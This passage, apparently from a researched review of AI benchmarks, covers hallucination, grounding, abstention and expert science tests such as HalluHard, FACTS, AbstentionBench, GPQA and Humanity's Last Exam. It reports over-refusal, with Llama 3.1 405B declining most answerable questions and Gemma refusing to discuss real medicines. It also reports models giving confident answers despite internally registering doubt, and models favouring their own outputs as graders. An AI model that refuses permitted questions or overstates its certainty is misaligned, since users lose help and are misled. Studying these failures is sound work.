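These models are from the second half of 2025. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same developer, and GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5. These errors were more common in programming languages with less material online. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5 made at least one in 29% of its Python responses and 62% of its Elixir responses.

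A gap of less than about five points in a single field of this table may be noise. When Fan and colleagues changed only GLM-4.7's temperature, a setting that controls how much its responses vary, its rate in law ranged from 64.6% to 69.4%. The two cases in which search seems to have made things worse, GPT-5.2-thinking in law and Claude Opus 4.5 in coding, may therefore be noise.

### What web search repairs

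Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2-thinking's by more than a quarter. It reduced bad references much more than it reduced misreported sources. Fan and colleagues give separate failure rates for the research questions, shown in the first two columns of the table below.

| Research questions | Reference fails | Content fails | Reference passes but content fails |
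|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | about 46% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | about 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | about 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | about 23% |

The last column is the difference between the other two, assuming that a claim with a failed reference also fails on content, as the published grading instructions for law require. Under this assumption, search helped GPT-5.2-thinking only by leading it to cite real papers more often. The share of its claims that cited a real paper that did not support them hardly changed, while for Claude Opus 4.5 that share fell by half.

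Fan and colleagues offer two explanations for what remains. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Claude also cited more encyclopedias, while GPT cited more research papers. An encyclopedia entry is easier to read and summarise correctly, so part of Claude's advantage may come from citing easier sources, which would not help a researcher who needs the original paper.

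A model with search can correctly answer nearly all short questions like those in SimpleQA, because a search snippet can contain the answer, such as a date. But to write a paragraph supported by a source, the model has to read the source and include only claims that the source supports.

### Later turns and reasoning

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, since each new answer follows the full text of the previous ones. As evidence, they measured the share of incorrect references in the first answer that appeared again later. This share was 20% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning but 4% for Claude Opus 4.5, so outright repetition can explain only a small part of the rise for some models.

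The follow-up questions may be another cause. The published instructions for law require the model that plays the user to ask something "specific and focused", and specific legal questions are likely to need more obscure sources. But in coding, rates fell in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to follow-up requests also being narrower, because a request to fix one function leaves less room for invention than a request to build a program. A test with the same follow-up questions but corrected earlier answers would separate the two causes.

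Some reasoning before the answer helped GPT-5.2 a great deal in law, but more reasoning did not reliably help further:

| Reasoning effort, law | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

At higher reasoning settings, both models cited more sources and made more claims, so they had more chances to make errors. Reasoning also helped GPT-5.2 much less outside law. At medium effort, its hallucination rate fell only from 79.4% to 75.3% in research and rose slightly in medicine. Reasoning can help a model apply a legal rule, but it cannot recover the contents of a paper the model does not remember.

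### Agreement with human annotators

To check the grader's work, two postgraduate students extracted about 120 claims themselves from ten responses to research questions and judged each one. This took around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. Fan and colleagues then compared three automatic graders with the labels the students agreed on.

| Agreement | Does the reference exist as described? | Does it support the claim? |
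|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's grader with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's grader agreed with the students most often on content, and it cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model. But there were so few claims that its lead was only about four verdicts over that model and about seven over SAFE. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, one annotator agreed with 94% of the grader's verdicts on references and 86% of those on content.

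Many disagreements were about how strict to be. For example, the grader rejected a reference to a physics-teaching paper because it gave the pages as 637–644 instead of the publisher's 637–645, but the students accepted it. The students also disagreed with each other about whether a source has to use the same terms as the claim or only express the same idea. Such mistakes could move a model's score by several points, but they are too few to explain the difference between 60% and 30%.

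### What the HalluHard rate means

Fan and colleagues define hallucination much as Bang and colleagues do in *HalluLens*, by whether a claim is supported rather than whether it is true. HalluHard measures this more narrowly, by checking whether the cited source exists and fully supports the claim. A claim fails if the model cites the wrong paper for it, even if the claim is well known and true, or if the source supports all but one detail.

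This rule makes sense because a sentence with a citation makes a claim about the world and a claim about what the source contains. In this case the second claim is false, and a lawyer who repeats it in court will be in trouble even if the legal point is sound. In the three fields with citations, the hallucination rate is therefore better read as the share of cited claims that a careful reader could not confirm from the citation. The 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 does not mean that three in five of its statements were untrue.

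The grader extracts only claims with citations, so a false statement without one doesn't affect the score. The measure also doesn't account for coverage. Fan and colleagues argue that drawing five claims from every response keeps models comparable, but a model that made only five safe claims would still score higher than one that made the same five and added 20 risky ones. A target like the one in F1@K would address this.

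The tests without search are also somewhat artificial because they ask a model to provide precise citations from memory. The published instructions for law do not suggest leaving out a citation the model cannot recall, so following them closely can lead it to invent one. The tests with search are closer to how a professional would use these models, and their hallucination rates are still around 30% to 40%.

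All this helps explain why GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact but between 65% and 85% on HalluHard. LongFact covers well-documented subjects and accepts a claim if evidence for it turns up anywhere on the web, while HalluHard's subjects can be as obscure as a paper with ten citations, and the evidence has to be in the source the model named. HalluHard also has longer conversations and a grader that reads full texts. Because Fan and colleagues changed all of these conditions together, the two rates do not show how much each one contributes. Grading the same HalluHard answers twice, once against the cited source and once against any reliable source, would show the effect of requiring evidence from the cited source.

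## How do benchmarks test faithfulness to a document, and questions that have no answer?

HalluHard's grader has to find a cited source before it can check a claim against it. A tester can avoid that search by putting the source in the prompt and telling the model to use nothing else. A claim then counts as correct if the supplied text supports it, even if the text is wrong.

### FACTS Grounding

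*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Google benchmark of 1,719 prompts, half of them private. Each prompt contains a document, a user's request and an instruction to rely only on the document. In one, the document is a study of pregnancy in women over 40, and the user asks for a summary of three kinds of complications. The documents average 2,500 tokens and can be as long as 32,000. Jacovi and colleagues removed requests that needed specialist knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so a failure is more likely to mean that the model didn't keep to the document.

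A response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. This is much stricter than FActScore, which gives credit for each supported fact. If a response makes 20 such claims and each has an independent 98% chance of being supported, the response will pass about two-thirds of the time.

A model could easily pass by saying almost nothing. For example, if asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it could reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", which is grounded but useless. The graders therefore also check whether a response addresses the request, and the response counts as inaccurate if all three agree that it does not. This check lowered scores by a few points at most, but it moved Gemini 1.5 Flash out of first place.

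The three graders were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a model's score was the average of their verdicts. Jacovi and colleagues used graders from three developers because models rated their own responses about 3% higher on average. The graders also differed in strictness. On the public prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 88% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses and GPT-4o accepted 73%.

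Version 2 keeps the prompts but replaces the graders with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly changes the grading instructions. Cheng and colleagues compared the verdicts of the old and new graders with human verdicts on 320 responses. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Grader | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly rejected (of 252) |
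|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (version 1) | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 (version 2) | 46 | 69 |

The new graders catch far more ungrounded responses, but they also reject many good ones. If these 320 responses are typical, a model that was always faithful to the document would score only about 78%. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model is faithful. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

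Version 2 also has no Anthropic grader, so Claude models can no longer benefit from a grader's preference for its own responses, while some Google and OpenAI models still can. A preference of about 3% is too small to explain large gaps between models, but it could change the order of models with close scores.

### Vectara's leaderboard and FaithBench

Since 2023, Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, has run a leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when summarizing. The original version used about 1,000 articles, many of them short news stories, and became too easy. Bang and colleagues report that by December 2024 many leading models had hallucination rates below 5%, with GPT-4o at 1.5%.

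In late 2025 Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 longer and more varied ones, as it explains in *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*. One is a personal account of panic attacks, and another is a passage from a technical manual about how the pins of a chip control the way it starts up. The test works in these steps:

1. The model summarises each article in at most 20% of its length. The prompt forbids it to infer anything or use its own knowledge, and gives it a sentence to use if it cannot summarise the text.
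2. A small model called HHEM, which Vectara trained to detect hallucinations, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
3. Vectara divides the number of hallucinated summaries by the number of articles the model summarised. It reports refusals separately, because a model could lower its rate by refusing difficult articles.

The small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at launch, at 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. According to DEV.co, Vectara last updated the leaderboard in May 2026 and now uses version 2.3 of HHEM. CodingFleet (2026) lists scores from that month, including 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among Anthropic's models, the smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the lowest rate at 9.8%, compared with 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

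One possible reason more capable models do worse is that they draw more inferences, which the prompt forbids even when they are sound. They may also write longer summaries, which have more room for error. Or the detector may be making mistakes.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Vectara, tested the detector in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model documents found by a search.) They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector catches and the share of faithful ones that it accepts. Guessing gives 50%. The open version of HHEM, which Vectara was then using for its leaderboard, averaged 66% on four datasets when it judged whole summaries. The best detector, GPT-4o, averaged 77%. The newer HHEM may be better, but a detector with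 errors of this size cannot reliably separate models whose hallucination rates differ by a percentage point or two.

One of the four datasets was FaithBench, a set of 75 articles from Vectara's original leaderboard, each with summaries by ten models. Its makers chose articles on whose summaries automatic detectors often disagreed, and people then labelled the hallucinations. Taking the most severe label that a majority of annotators gave, Tamber and colleagues' figures divide the 750 summaries as follows:

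| Label | Meaning | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Contradicts the article or adds something unsupported | 396 |
| Questionable | Annotators could not classify it clearly | 67 |
| Benign | Adds something true that is not in the article | 84 |
| Consistent | No hallucination | 203 |

We can infer little about ordinary articles from these shares, because the examples were deliberately chosen to be difficult. The selection was also unfair to the detectors used to make it, including HHEM, which had a balanced accuracy of only 53% on FaithBench.

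Tamber and colleagues used the labels to build a better grader, FaithJudge. It grades a new summary of an article using other summaries of the same article, along with people's notes on their errors. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the underlying model, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose from at most 69% to 84%. But people must annotate several summaries of every article before the method can use it, so adding new articles takes a lot of work.

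The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.9% for GPT-4o on FaithJudge's leaderboard. GPT-4o's rate is ten times higher than on Vectara's original leaderboard. The harder material explains part of the difference, and the stricter grader may explain some of the rest.

### Hallucinating or disobeying?

Fan and colleagues object that tests of this kind depend heavily on instruction-following. A model must keep to the supplied text when told to, so the result may not cleanly measure its tendency to hallucinate. For example, if a model summarises a review of a concert in Vienna and adds that Vienna is the capital of Austria, it breaks the rule against outside knowledge but does not mislead anyone.

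Jacovi and colleagues include this restraint in what they want to measure. They argue that a model should leave out outside knowledge even when it conflicts with the document. Contamination is possible because their documents come from the web, so models may have seen them in training. But the requests are new, and they argue that pre-training on a document does not teach a model to answer from that document alone.

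For some uses, a model should answer from the document it is given rather than from general knowledge. A lawyer who asks what a contract says about notice periods wants the terms of that contract, even if they are unusual. Bang and colleagues describe FaithEval, a benchmark that tests this by supplying texts that contradict common knowledge. Models often answered from common knowledge instead of the text.

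The objection concerns a minor part of the problem, at least for the models and articles in FaithBench. Of the 547 summaries labeled with any kind of hallucination, 84 (15%) had nothing worse than a true addition. Most contradicted the article or added something that neither the article nor general knowledge supported. A benchmark that reports true additions separately lets readers decide whether to count them.

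### The FACTS suite

FACTS Grounding is now one of four tests in the FACTS suite, alongside these:

- **FACTS Multimodal** has about 1,500 questions about images. Annotators wrote a rubric for each one, dividing the facts into essential and non-essential. An answer must cover the essential facts and contradict nothing in the rubric, the image or common knowledge. A model that correctly identifies a locomotive but gives the wrong year for its introduction fails.
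- **FACTS Parametric** consists of closed-book questions that open-weight models could not answer.
- **FACTS Search** has 1,884 questions for models with a search tool. Many take several steps, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* (*Grave of the Vampire*). Every model uses the same search engine, so the test compares how well they use it.

The overall FACTS score is the average of a model's accuracy on the four tests. These are some of the results that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025. The leaderboard accepts new models, so the current standings may differ.

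| Model | FACTS score | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.9 | 58.3 | 41.5 | 16.0 | 67.9 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 have almost the same average score but different strengths. Claude scored 62.1 on grounding, 26 points above o3, and 30.6 on closed-book questions, 26 points below o3. Claude is therefore the better choice for summarizing contracts, and o3 for recalling obscure facts without a search.

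It also doesn't show how often models abstain. GPT-5 mini abstained on 68% of the closed-book questions and was right on 50% of those it attempted. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on 14% and was right on 36% of its attempts. If each wrong answer lost a point, GPT-5 mini would have a net score of about 0 and Claude about −25, the reverse of their order on FACTS Parametric.

### Questions about things that do not exist

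When a closed-book question has a real answer, it can be unclear whether a model should have abstained, because it might have been able to answer correctly. Testers can remove that doubt by asking about something they invented. Any details the model gives about it are then made up, so the tester needs no reference answer.

HalluLens, the benchmark by Bang and colleagues, includes two sets of invented names. The first has 8,000 names, 2,000 each for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. Bang and colleagues made them by mixing words from real names, then checked the results against the databases the real names came from. One result is *Penapis lusitanica*, supposedly an animal.

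The second set has 1,950 invented businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. A language model often recognises that a name it invented is not real, which would give it an advantage, so Bang and colleagues had two models propose names and a third combine them, rotating the roles. They then searched the web to make sure each name was unused.

The prompts ask for information as if the thing existed, for example "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?" A grader decides whether each response treats the thing as real, and the false acceptance rate is the share of responses that do. The table compares this rate with how often the same models declined to answer HalluLens's short questions from Wikipedia, which do have answers.

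| Model | Accepted mixed names | Accepted invented businesses, events and products | Declined answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 7% | 52% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% | 8% |

Llama 3.1 405B was the best at rejecting invented names, but it also declined more than half of the questions that had answers. The false acceptance rate should therefore be paired with a test on real subjects. The Gemma models show the same problem on a smaller scale, refusing to discuss real medicines as well as invented ones.

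All 13 models that Bang and colleagues tested accepted mixed names more often than entirely invented ones. One explanation is that the parts of a mixed name are real and appeared in the models' training data. But the two sets of names also cover different subjects, and a plausible species is probably harder to rule out than a bookstore.

### Invented things and obscure ones

Fan and colleagues compared invented subjects with obscure real ones more directly. They wrote 350 short questions, 50 in each of seven groups. Three groups covered extremely obscure or invented facts in geography, history and science. The other four covered artworks and research papers, with one group of real items and one of invented items for each. The real artworks were by lesser-known artists showing in local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations. The wording followed the same templates for real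 and invented items:

| | Real but obscure | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| Artwork | "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar | "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte |
| Paper | A study of people who donated blood plasma after COVID-19, with six citations | "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials" |

Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often on the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that invented items have left no consistent trace in the training data, so a model can detect that they are unfamiliar. Obscure real items have left a faint trace, so the model partly recognises them and guesses, because a guess has some chance of being right. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that training rewards guessing.

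The explanation is still a hypothesis, because Fan and colleagues did not measure what the models had seen in training. Models might also reject the invented items because of their style. "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", for example, sounds like a title that a language model would produce. The groups are small too, and with 50 questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

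Even so, tests with invented names measure only whether a model recognizes that a subject is completely unfamiliar. Most people ask about things that exist, and a model is more likely to mislead them about a subject it has only partly learned, such as a real paper whose title it has seen but whose findings it doesn't know. A model could reject every invented paper and still make up the results of real ones. A low false acceptance rate therefore shows that one kind of hallucination is rare, and it should not stand in for an overall hallucination rate. A high rate is more informative, because a model that describes invented animals is probably also unreliable about obscure real ones.

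### Missing information and false premises

A question can also be unanswerable when everything in it is real. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned. Their benchmark, from Meta, combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions and covers six situations, illustrated here with made-up examples:

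| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | How many people will live on Mars in 2150? |
| The question assumes something false | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| The answer may have changed since training | Who holds the marathon world record now? |
| The answer is a matter of opinion | Is opera better than ballet? |
| The context lacks a necessary detail | A train travels for two hours. How far does it go? |
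| The user's intention is unclear | Who won the final? |

Kirichenko and colleagues built some of the datasets from existing tests. For a version of the science benchmark GPQA, they took questions that begin with background information and deleted everything before the final question. They kept the original questions, so the benchmark can also detect a model that abstains when it should answer.

In this benchmark, a model abstains if it declines to answer, expresses uncertainty, points out a false assumption or answers only part of the question. Llama 3.1 8B labels each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

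Recall ranged from almost 100% on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, although size usually improves accuracy greatly. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained to reason at length before answering abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were made from. They compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained less even on mathematics and science, which their training had emphasised. When s1.1 was allowed to reason at greater length, its accuracy rose but its abstention either stayed level or fell.

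The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave definite final answers. Sometimes a model filled in the missing information and then solved the resulting problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models internally register that a problem cannot be solved but fail to abstain.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in training discourages models from abstaining. Developers often train reasoning models on problems with answers that a program can check, and a model that sees only solvable problems is never rewarded for abstaining. Results from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training, provide some support. Abstention generally improved in the earlier stages, except on questions with missing context, and fell after the stage that rewarded correct answers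 to checkable problems.

Both reasoning and ordinary models abstained more often when a system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before the user's question, described situations that call for abstaining. The prompt caused few unnecessary abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it improves a model's reasoning about uncertainty. Moon's experiments support this doubt, because one line about abstaining changed the models' behavior far more than the actual risk of being wrong did.

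The finding that reasoning makes models less willing to abstain rests mainly on two pairs of models from early 2025, and later evidence is mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues found no clear pattern when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1. In the 350-question experiment, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning, especially on obscure real items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

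The two experiments also test different skills. A model has to detect a missing number in the question about the dog's dose, but a gap in its own memory when asked about an obscure paper. Training could improve one skill without improving the other, so a benchmark that tests only one cannot establish that a model abstains when it should.

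## How are expert-level science questions written?

The obscure facts in tests such as SimpleQA are hard to remember but easy to check, because anyone can open the source. An expert science question should be hard because answering it takes years of training. If a skilled outsider cannot find the answer even with a search engine, they cannot check it either, so only other specialists can confirm it. When those specialists disagree, the question may be difficult or it may be faulty.

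### GPQA

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, in November 2023. Its questions cover biology, physics and chemistry and have four options each. The writers held PhDs in these fields or were studying for them. Each question went through these steps:

1. A specialist writes the question and explains the answer.
2. Another specialist in the same field answers it and comments on it, and the writer revises it.
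3. A further specialist answers the revised version.
4. Three non-experts, who are trained in other fields, try to answer it with unrestricted access to the web.

Question writers earned bonuses when specialists answered their questions correctly and when non-experts did not. The people answering earned more for correct answers.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the specialists got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards. The non-experts got 34% right after more than 30 minutes online. Random guessing would get 25% right. If people guessed at random whenever they did not know the answer, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%.

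One of the biology examples published with GPQA asks which of four mitochondrial proteins is least likely to carry a mutation from a father to his children. Most of these proteins come from genes in the cell nucleus, which both parents pass on. The answer is NADH dehydrogenase 2, because its gene is in the mitochondrion's own DNA, which children almost always inherit from their mother. Someone could find each gene's location with a search engine, but they would first have to realise that the location matters.

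GPQA comes in three nested sets of 546, 448 and 198 questions. Developers nearly always report results on the smallest, GPQA Diamond. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a page by the model-testing company Vals AI, this set consists of questions that the specialists answered correctly and no more than one of the three non-experts did.

Many sources, including the agent-training paper *USA* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, report the specialists' 65% and the non-experts' 34% for these 198 questions, but the figures describe the whole collection. A question qualified for Diamond only if at most one of three non-experts answered it correctly, so the non-experts' score on Diamond cannot be higher than 33.3%. The specialists' answers also helped decide which questions were included, so their score on Diamond would overstate their accuracy. A fair human baseline for Diamond requires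 people whose answers were not used to select the questions.

A high score on GPQA Diamond is mostly evidence about physics and chemistry, because very few of its questions are about biology. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports scores by subject, and those percentages are possible only if 19 questions are biology, 93 chemistry and 86 physics. Each biology question is therefore worth more than five percentage points of the biology score. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each question, o1 scored 68.4% in biology and the earlier o1-preview scored 73.7%, a difference of one question.

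### From 39% to saturation

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out, according to *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The other scores below are for GPQA Diamond. Vals AI measured all of them except the last, which comes from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 50% |
| o1 | 2024 | 73% |
| o3 | 2025 | 84% |
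| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2026 | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 96% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, missing about seven of the 198 questions. On a test of this size, a score near 95% has a margin of error of about three points, and more than a dozen of the models that Vals AI tested score within that range. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models because it is saturated.

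Developers' own scores seem reliable here. Epoch AI compared them with its own runs and found small gaps for models such as Grok 4 (87.5% against 87.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (86.4% against 84.8%).

### Humanity's Last Exam

By early 2025 GPQA was becoming too easy. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, had by then built a much larger replacement, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). An open call drew questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

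Contributors had to write original questions with short, unambiguous answers that a web search would not find. They could draw on unpublished research but could not write about weapons of mass destruction. They submitted each draft through a website that tested it on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If the answer was a word, number or expression, every model had to get the question wrong. For multiple-choice questions, one model could be right, to allow for a lucky guess.

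| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Attempts on the website | over 70,000 |
| Hard enough for the models to fail | about 13,000 |
| Public questions approved after two rounds of review | 2,700 |
| Final public set | 2,500 |

Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* describes the last step, which is checking the questions after publication. The organisers paid people to report errors. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with search, and removed those that were easy to find on the web. Some replacements came from a reserve pool. They keep a separate set of questions private.

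Humanity's Last Exam had weaker human review than GPQA. Its reviewers had graduate degrees in the relevant field and scored each question against a rubric, but they did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. In GPQA, specialists had to answer each question themselves. The Humanity's Last Exam process therefore showed that its questions were hard for models, but relied more on contributors to supply correct answers. Later audits found a substantial number of answers that experts dispute.

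About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest require an exact answer. About 14% require the model to understand an image. *ReThinker* (2026) counts 2,158 text-only questions, of which 45% are mathematics and 10% are biology or medicine. One published ecology question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Answering it requires specialist knowledge of anatomy, whereas many of the mathematics questions require a long derivation.

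The filter kept the first scores very low. GPT-4o got 2.7% right and o1 got 8.0%. They scored above zero because models give different answers on different attempts. The best early result was 13.4%, by o3-mini on the text-only questions. Because o3-mini was not one of the filtering models, part of its lead over o1 may come from the filter.

Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly score above 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The top score on Scale AI's leaderboard was 25.3% that August, and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* later reported 48.4% for Gemini 3. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first at 61.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 second at 59.1%.

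Scores from different sources are often not comparable. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* points out that people confuse results on the full exam with results on the text-only part, and that many leaderboards leave out models that use tools. A more basic problem, according to a University of Sydney article (2026), is that developers optimise their models for such leaderboards, much as students cram for an exam. Scores on the private questions would help show how much of the rise is due to this, but Scale AI was not publishing any when it last described its method.

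### Calibration error

Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration by asking models for their confidence, as Wei and colleagues did with SimpleQA. It groups answers with similar confidence and combines the gaps between average confidence and accuracy into a single number:

calibration error = √( Σ (nᵢ / n) × (accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ)² )

Here nᵢ is the number of answers in group i and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 50% of them right, and gives another 50 with 30% confidence and gets 10% right. The gaps are 40 and 20 percentage points. The calibration error is about 32%, slightly more than the average gap of 30 points, because squaring gives the larger gap more weight.

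GPT-4o had a calibration error of 89%. Because it answered so few questions correctly, its average stated confidence must have been roughly 80% or more. Phan and colleagues take errors of this size as a sign of hallucination, because the models gave wrong answers with high confidence instead of indicating uncertainty.

As with SimpleQA, the filter exaggerates overconfidence. The effect is stronger here because nearly all the filtering models had to answer a question incorrectly for it to be included. The grader also affects the measure by recording a confidence of 100% when a response does not state one.

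A model's calibration error can fall because it answers more questions correctly, even if it is no better at judging its own answers. A model that always states 90% confidence has an error of 85% when it gets 5% of the questions right, and 30% when it gets 60% right. Comparing models with similar accuracy avoids this problem. In August 2025, two of the leading models on Scale AI's leaderboard had accuracies of 21.6% and 20.3%. The second expressed much more doubt about its answers, and its calibration error was 34%, compared with 72% for the first.

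### FrontierScience

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam grade only the final answer, but scientific work rarely ends in one letter or number. In December 2025, OpenAI released FrontierScience, which has one set of questions with short answers and another that requires extended analysis.

| | Olympiad | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 42 former olympiad medallists or coaches | 45 doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors |
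| Public questions | 100 | 60 |
| Independent reviews of each question | At least one | At least two |
| Marking | Short answer | 10-point rubric, with 7 points needed to pass |
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 25% |

Writers had to produce new problems but could start from existing ideas. OpenAI tested drafts on its internal models and rejected or changed any the models handled well. It dropped a question if the writer and a reviewer could not agree. The writers produced more than 700 questions, and OpenAI keeps those outside the public set private to check for contamination.

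The answer to an Olympiad question is usually a number or an expression in physics and chemistry, but it can be a phrase in biology. One biology question gives the lengths of the RNA molecules found in human cells after treatment with two drugs, and the solver has to identify what mainly controls how the cells splice one gene's RNA. The answer is the speed at which the enzyme RNA polymerase moves along the gene. Most questions in this set are in physics and chemistry because questions with answers that a grader can verify are easier to write in those subjects.

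The Research questions are split equally among physics, chemistry and biology. Each is meant to resemble part of a real project and to take a scientist at least three to five hours. One chemistry question asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms affects a family of dyes called phthalocyanines. Its rubric gives a full point for explaining why older methods of synthesis offer little control over those positions, and half a point for a vaguer mention of the methods' limits.

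GPT-5.2's 25% on the Research set is the share of questions on which it earned at least 7 points, not the share of total points it earned. A model that earned 6 points on every question would score 0%, while one that earned 7 points on a quarter of the questions and nothing on the rest would score 25%. With only 60 questions, the margin of error is around 11 percentage points, and a score for biology alone, which has 20 questions, is even less certain.

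Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the Olympiad set, almost level with GPT-5.2, and the older GPT-5 tied with GPT-5.2 on the Research set. Newer models have since replaced all three. Wang and colleagues expect that using OpenAI's models to filter the questions puts those models at a disadvantage, but the grader is also an OpenAI model, GPT-5, which could have the opposite effect.

### What an expert baseline means

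A model that passes the expert baseline has outscored only the people who were tested, under the conditions they were given. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge, requires developers to state how much time people had and what resources they could use. If the participants were rushed or poorly motivated, the baseline will be too low and the model will look more capable than it is.

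The accuracy of GPQA's specialists rose nine points, to 74%, when Rein and colleagues discounted the mistakes the specialists acknowledged. Those mistakes came from carelessness more than lack of knowledge. The remaining 26% of answers did not match the reference answers, possibly because some questions fell outside the specialists' areas. A PhD in chemistry covers a narrow part of the subject, and a specialist in catalysts may never have studied the quantum mechanics of molecules. Some of the reference answers may also be wrong.

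OpenAI recruited a new group of people with PhDs in 2024 to get a baseline for Diamond. They scored just under 70%, compared with 78% for o1, according to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. OpenAI concluded only that o1 was better at "solving some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve".

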